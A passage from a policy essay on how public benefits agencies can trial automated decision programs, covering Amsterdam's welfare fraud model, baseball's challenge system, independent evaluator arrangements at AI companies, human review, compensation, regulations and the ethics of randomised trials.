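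The new pilot starts at its own first stage, with a doctor still reviewing each acne prescription. Choosing a new treatment is harder than continuing an old one, so it would be a mistake to let the pilot skip these reviews because Doctronic's renewals had gone well. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor, has a similar worry about "scope creep", in which companies could change a product significantly after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

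### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam stopped at an early stage with Smart Check, a model it had built to pick out welfare applications that might contain fraud or errors, so that investigators could look into them. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project in 2025. The designers had taken unusual care, choosing a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect and leaving out nationality, gender and age. When an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, they reweighted the training data, which reduced the difference.

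The city then ran the model on real applications alongside its caseworkers. It was no better than they were at identifying applications that needed investigation, and it would have led to more people being investigated. It was also biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city dropped it.

The live pilot decided the matter because the city had a human baseline and a clear purpose for Smart Check, which was to catch more errors while investigating fewer people and to treat groups fairly. If the city had measured only the number of suspicious applications found, it could have presented the extra investigations as a success. Stopping was also easy at that point because the caseworkers were still doing their jobs. The result is evidence against this model rather than every program that might do the task, but it shows that correcting a bias in old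 cases may not correct it in new ones.

### Automated balls and strikes

Baseball reached a compromise on automating umpires' calls. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire must decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest. Cameras can now locate the ball more precisely than an umpire can. The independent Atlantic League began using an automated system for these calls in 2019, and Major League Baseball then tested it in its minor leagues for several years.

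In 2023, Triple-A baseball, the level just below the majors, used software to call every pitch in some games. In others, the umpire made the calls, and a team could challenge a few of them and have the software decide. The same teams and players therefore played under both systems, which is close to a proper comparative test. Triple-A dropped full automation during the 2024 season and kept the challenges.

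The league tried challenges in major-league spring training in 2025. Teams made about four per game, and the software overturned 52 percent of the challenged calls. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so that figure is not the umpires' overall error rate. In September 2025 the league approved the system for the 2026 season. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge, and they must do so at once, without help from the bench.

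If accuracy had been the only goal, the league would have chosen full automation. At four challenges a game, the software corrects about two calls, so if an umpire misjudges ten pitches, eight wrong calls will stand. But players and fans generally preferred challenges. Under full automation, catchers would also have gained nothing from their skill at receiving borderline pitches so that they look like strikes. Some people would call that deceiving the umpire, but the league could reasonably treat it as part of the game, since baseball games exist mainly to entertain people. A benefits agency has no similar reason to leave eight of every ten errors uncorrected.

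The agency could still use baseball's arrangement, in which a person decides first and software makes the final decision on a few calls. Utah's plan reverses those roles, with software deciding and a doctor checking some of its decisions. At the agency, caseworkers would decide every claim, and anyone they refused could have the program check the decision, with no limit on the number of challenges. If the program found that the applicant qualified, the agency would pay. The program would then have real authority, including over people with a reason to cheat, but it could never take a benefit away from anyone.

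## Safeguards for the test and for the people it affects

A staged handover limits how many people a bad program can harm, but only if someone reports the results honestly and acts on them. Suppliers want to sell the program, managers may have promised savings, and a claimant who loses her benefit during the test has little power over either. The table lists ten safeguards, the failure each one prevents, and when the benefits agency would first need it.

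| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Needed from |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator independent of the supplier and the agency | People with a stake in the result grade the program | Silent running |
| Measures and stopping rules published in advance | Officials choose the measure, or the moment to stop, that gives the result they want | Silent running |
| Results published whatever they show | The public hears only about successes | Silent running |
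| A log of every decision and program version | The agency finds a flaw but not the people it harmed | Silent running |
| Security testing and a channel for reporting exploits | Fraudsters learn of a trick before the agency does | Just before the program gains authority |
| A named person who can suspend the program | Everyone sees a problem and waits for someone else to act | First authority |
| Appeal to a person with power to reverse the decision | A wrong decision stands | First authority |
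| Compensation | Claimants pay for the agency's mistakes | First authority |
| Enough trained staff to take the work back | The agency keeps a bad program because nobody else can do the work | First authority |
| An end date, after which authority lapses unless renewed | A trial becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should | First authority |

Unpublished failures do the most damage when many agencies run tests. Suppose 40 agencies each test a program that is exactly as good as their caseworkers. At the usual 5 percent significance level, chance will make about one program look significantly better and about one significantly worse. If agencies publish only their successes, the public will see one favourable trial, which the supplier can quote to every other agency. Agencies can prevent this by publicly registering each trial before it starts, with a date for publishing the results,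 so that people can notice if a report is missing.

An agency that sets up a channel for reporting exploits needs to promise not to prosecute people who test the program in good faith and report what they find. Paying them also helps. The reward can be much smaller than the proceeds of fraud, because people who report an exploit don't risk prison.

### Choosing an independent evaluator

An evaluator needs to be free of pressure from the supplier and the agency, with enough access to find problems that either has missed or hidden. AI companies have recently begun letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Public agencies can learn from the terms of these arrangements, including the terms that are weak.

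In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". The company also said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their reports.

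The right to redact can matter more in practice than the right to veto. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, followed about two weeks later. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers.

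This is probably because the earlier review relied only on a report the company had written, while the later one drew on confidential material. Evaluators with more access learn more that they can't publish. But METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust.

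OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

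Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the team can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They may, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

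The table shows which of these terms a public agency could copy and which it should change.

| Term in the companies' agreements | What a public agency could do |
|---|---|
| Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI | Copy it, and have the legislature or its audit office pay the evaluator |
| OpenAI may not redact a finding from Apollo Research merely because it is unfavourable | Copy it |
| Evaluators can say how redactions affected their conclusions | Copy it |
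| Transluce reports which requests for access OpenAI declined | Copy it |
| An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted report | Copy it, but send the report to a body outside the agency, such as the state auditor |
| OpenAI approves the individual evaluators | Let the supplier object only on grounds of security or conflict of interest, and have the auditor rule on the objection |
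| OpenAI decides whether to grant more access | Write full access into the purchase contract |
| Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Publish results for every version that decides claims |

Evaluators of AI companies depend on voluntary cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could withdraw partway through. A public agency has more leverage because it can refuse to buy from a supplier that won't accept its terms. But the agency also has a stake in the result, so the evaluator also needs direct access to the agency's files and staff. In the Robodebt case, the Ombudsman approved an unlawful scheme after an official misled him.

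Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A state auditor who has never examined a language model will probably need to hire people who have.

### A person who reviews every decision

The most common safeguard in law is a human who reviews each decision before it takes effect. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such review, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. He argues that they assume, without anyone having checked, that people can do what the policies ask, such as noticing when the software is wrong. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. The requirement then makes matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty program and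 letting suppliers and managers blame its mistakes on the clerk who approved them.

Under Green's proposal, an agency could use the program with human review, but it would first have to justify in writing why it should use the program at all, with evidence that the planned form of review works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the program until the justification had been approved.

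A large field experiment gives a more favourable picture of expert judgment. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that used the same facts about applicants but were trained on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave more than 70 percent of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. Showing officers the higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the models disagreed substantially.

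The officers therefore didn't pass on arbitrary differences between the models. But this is not evidence that they would catch a program's mistakes, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. They also had an easier role than most reviewers. The score was one item in a file they were already reading, and no applicant was admitted or rejected because of the score alone. A caseworker who has to confirm a refusal, by contrast, starts with a decision already made, and it is easiest to let it stand.

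Other field studies that Lee and colleagues cite had mixed results. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect used their judgment to reduce the gap between Black and white children in the share of reports sent for investigation to 9 percent, from the 20 percent that would have resulted from following the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, judges who departed from a recommended bail decision were more likely to impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white ones.

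Suppose the benefits agency's program errs on 3 percent of claims and its caseworkers err on 5 percent. Reviewers who copy the program cost the agency money without reducing errors, and reviewers who ignore it raise the error rate to 5 percent. If all errors count equally, review reduces errors only when more than half of the reviewers' changes are correct. The agency can check this with a blind review of the changed decisions.

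In practice, staffing may determine whether people keep reviewing decisions. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was speaking as a security specialist about AI agents, not about decisions on benefits, and he also wanted the agents to have minimal privileges and the agency to monitor them continuously. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection took the opposite view at the same event. But Rojas's complaint applies to benefits offices too, and an understaffed office can meet a review requirement on paper by spending less time on each file.

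Suppose the agency can afford ten reviewers, who together work 17,000 hours a year. If they review all 100,000 claims, they have about ten minutes for each. If the program refuses 30,000 of those claims, they could spend half an hour on every refusal and still have time to spend half an hour on each of 4,000 randomly chosen approvals. This is probably a better use of their time, because wrong refusals do the most harm, and the random sample would still reveal common errors among the approvals.

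### Taking the work back

The power to suspend a program is of little use if the agency has dismissed the people who could take over its work. Suppose the agency has cut its caseworkers from 100 to 20 when it discovers a serious flaw that takes eight weeks to repair. About 15,400 claims arrive during the repair, and the remaining caseworkers can decide about 3,100 of them. The person responsible may well keep using a program known to be faulty to avoid a backlog of more than 12,000 claims.

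The agency could afford to keep staff in reserve. At the costs used earlier, 20 caseworkers would cost $2.4 million a year, about a fifth of what the agency would save by automating every claim. They could hear appeals and decide the random sample of claims that the agency uses for comparison, which would also keep them in practice. The agency should also plan how to work through the backlog, starting with claimants who have no other income, and should rehearse the plan by switching the program off at one office for a week.

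The person who can suspend the program should not be its manager and should not need anyone's permission. If the results cross a published threshold and that person leaves the program running, they should have to publish their reasons the same day.

With an end date, a mediocre program stops unless somebody defends it using its results, instead of continuing until somebody has the energy to stop it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has such a limit, since it allows only one extension. However, if the caseworkers have left by the end date, the agency will have to renew the program. The decision should therefore come at least six months before the end date, to leave time to hire and train people.

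### Appeals and compensation

Appeals help only the people who file them. Suppose the program wrongly refuses 2,000 people a year, 30 percent of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 percent of the refusals appealed. That corrects 480 mistakes and leaves 1,520. The agency can correct more of them by accepting appeals over the phone and by continuing to pay existing benefits during the appeal. It can correct even more by treating each successful appeal as a report of a possible flaw and reopening similar cases, including those of people who never appealed.

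Paying the missing benefit doesn't undo an eviction. In many legal systems, a claimant seeking damages for further losses has to prove that somebody was careless, which is hard when the agency and the supplier hold the evidence. The agency could instead pay fixed compensation without requiring proof of fault. At $500 for each month of delay, 2,000 wrong refusals a year, lasting an average of three months, would cost $3 million. Resolving them twice as fast would save half of that, which would give managers a financial reason to speed up appeals. But they would also have a reason to reject valid appeals, so someone outside the agency should decide those that involve compensation.

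People whom caseworkers wrongly refuse should receive the same payments. Otherwise the agency would pay for the program's mistakes but not the caseworkers', and might keep the caseworkers even if they did worse than the program.

The agency should pay the claimant first, then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier caused the flaw. The claimant then doesn't have to work out whether the agency or the supplier was responsible, a problem critics have raised about Utah's pilot. General liability law may not help her. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, and does not cover purely financial losses such as a missing benefit.

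### Rules for trials

The EU, the United States and Canada regulate such trials differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can test high-risk software in a *regulatory sandbox*, a controlled program that a public authority supervises. Article 60 also permits tests in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, before the software goes into service. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk uses, including decisions about benefits, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also gave member states more time to set up their sandboxes.

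The US rules for federal agencies come from M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. The memorandum exempts small pilots under certain conditions, and it doesn't bind state agencies like the one in the running example.

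Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV, and publish the result, before putting the system into production.

| | EU, Article 60 tests | US, exempt pilots | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A public authority approves the test plan | The agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks the pilot | The department completes an impact assessment |
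| Consent | Informed consent, with an exception for some law enforcement tests | Notice and a choice where possible | Notice, but not consent |
| Length | Six months, with a possible extension of six more | Limited, but with no fixed maximum | No fixed maximum |
| Human role | People must be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions | The usual minimum practices apply where practicable | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV |

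The EU's rules protect participants best, since people can also withdraw at any time without giving a reason. But a year is too short to measure rare errors or the effects of long use, so most of a comparative test would have to take place after the software enters service, under the Act's ordinary rules. The American exemption is flexible enough for a long test but relies heavily on one official inside the agency. Canada's directive lets software decide alone at the two lower levels. A disability claim would probably rank higher, because a refusal can have serious and lasting effects. In that case the program could not decide alone, whatever the test showed, unless the government changed the directive. Green's objection also applies to the directive's requirement for a human decision.

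None of these rules includes a general requirement that agencies using the software compare it with human decision-makers. An agency could satisfy all of them and still not know whether its software is better than its staff.

### The ethics of randomising people's cases

Many people feel it is wrong to assign citizens' cases at random. Two women with the same injury might get different decisions because of a coin toss, and neither can take her claim to another government. Chance already decides which caseworker each of them gets, which partly answers the objection, but an agency that adds more randomness for research needs a better justification.

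The usual justification for a medical trial is that nobody yet knows which treatment is better, so neither group is knowingly put at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues applied this principle to admissions. They considered it unethical to show officers a deliberately lowered score, so they compared two similarly accurate models, and no applicant got a score from a model known to be worse. The benefits agency can meet this standard by starting the trial only after silent running suggests that the program is about as good as its caseworkers, and by stopping once the evidence clearly favours one of them.

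Whether the agency also needs consent depends on what the trial could do to people. Where the law leaves the choice open, these would be reasonable rules:

| Trial | Consent |
|---|---|
| The program decides on paper only | Public notice is enough |
| A caseworker decides, with or without the program's advice | Individual notice is enough |
| The program decides, and a person can quickly reverse the decision | Individual notice, with a right to choose a caseworker instead |
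| The agency collects extra medical information or interviews people | Consent |
| A mistake could cause lasting harm, such as time in jail or the loss of a home | Consent, or leave these cases out |

Limiting a trial to people who consent can make its results misleading. Suppose caseworkers err on 5 percent of all claims, while the program errs on 2 percent of simple claims and 20 percent of complicated ones. If a fifth of claims are complicated, the program's overall error rate is 5.6 percent, which is worse than the caseworkers' rate. But people with complicated claims may be more reluctant to take part. If they make up only 5 percent of the volunteers, the program's error rate in the trial will be 2.9 percent, and the agency will conclude that the program is much better than the caseworkers. More people usually stay in a trial if they are allowed to opt out than if they are asked to opt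 in. The agency can also run the program on the claims of those who opt out, without using its decisions, to see whether it would have done worse on them.

Consent is also less meaningful when someone urgently needs money and fears that refusing will count against her. The agency has to make clear that refusing won't count against anyone, and caseworkers should decide the claims of people who refuse as quickly as other claims.

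The agency can reduce the harm further by having examiners review every disputed refusal within a month and paying anyone who turns out to qualify. A claimant wrongly refused because of the random assignment would then wait a few weeks for the benefit instead of losing it. The evaluators need these reviews anyway to find out which decisions were right.

If an agency is going to use a process on everyone anyway, leaving it untested is a greater wrong than testing it. Suppose a new program would wrongly decide 10 percent of claims, twice the caseworkers' rate. A trial on 2,000 claims would cause about 100 extra mistakes, whereas introducing the program everywhere would cause 5,000 in the first year, and without a comparison group the agency may not notice. The same reasoning applies to an old process whose errors nobody has measured, if a promising alternative exists and people are losing homes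 or income in the meantime. But the agency should not randomise anyone's claim if no result would change its policy, because the claimants would bear the risk without any benefit.
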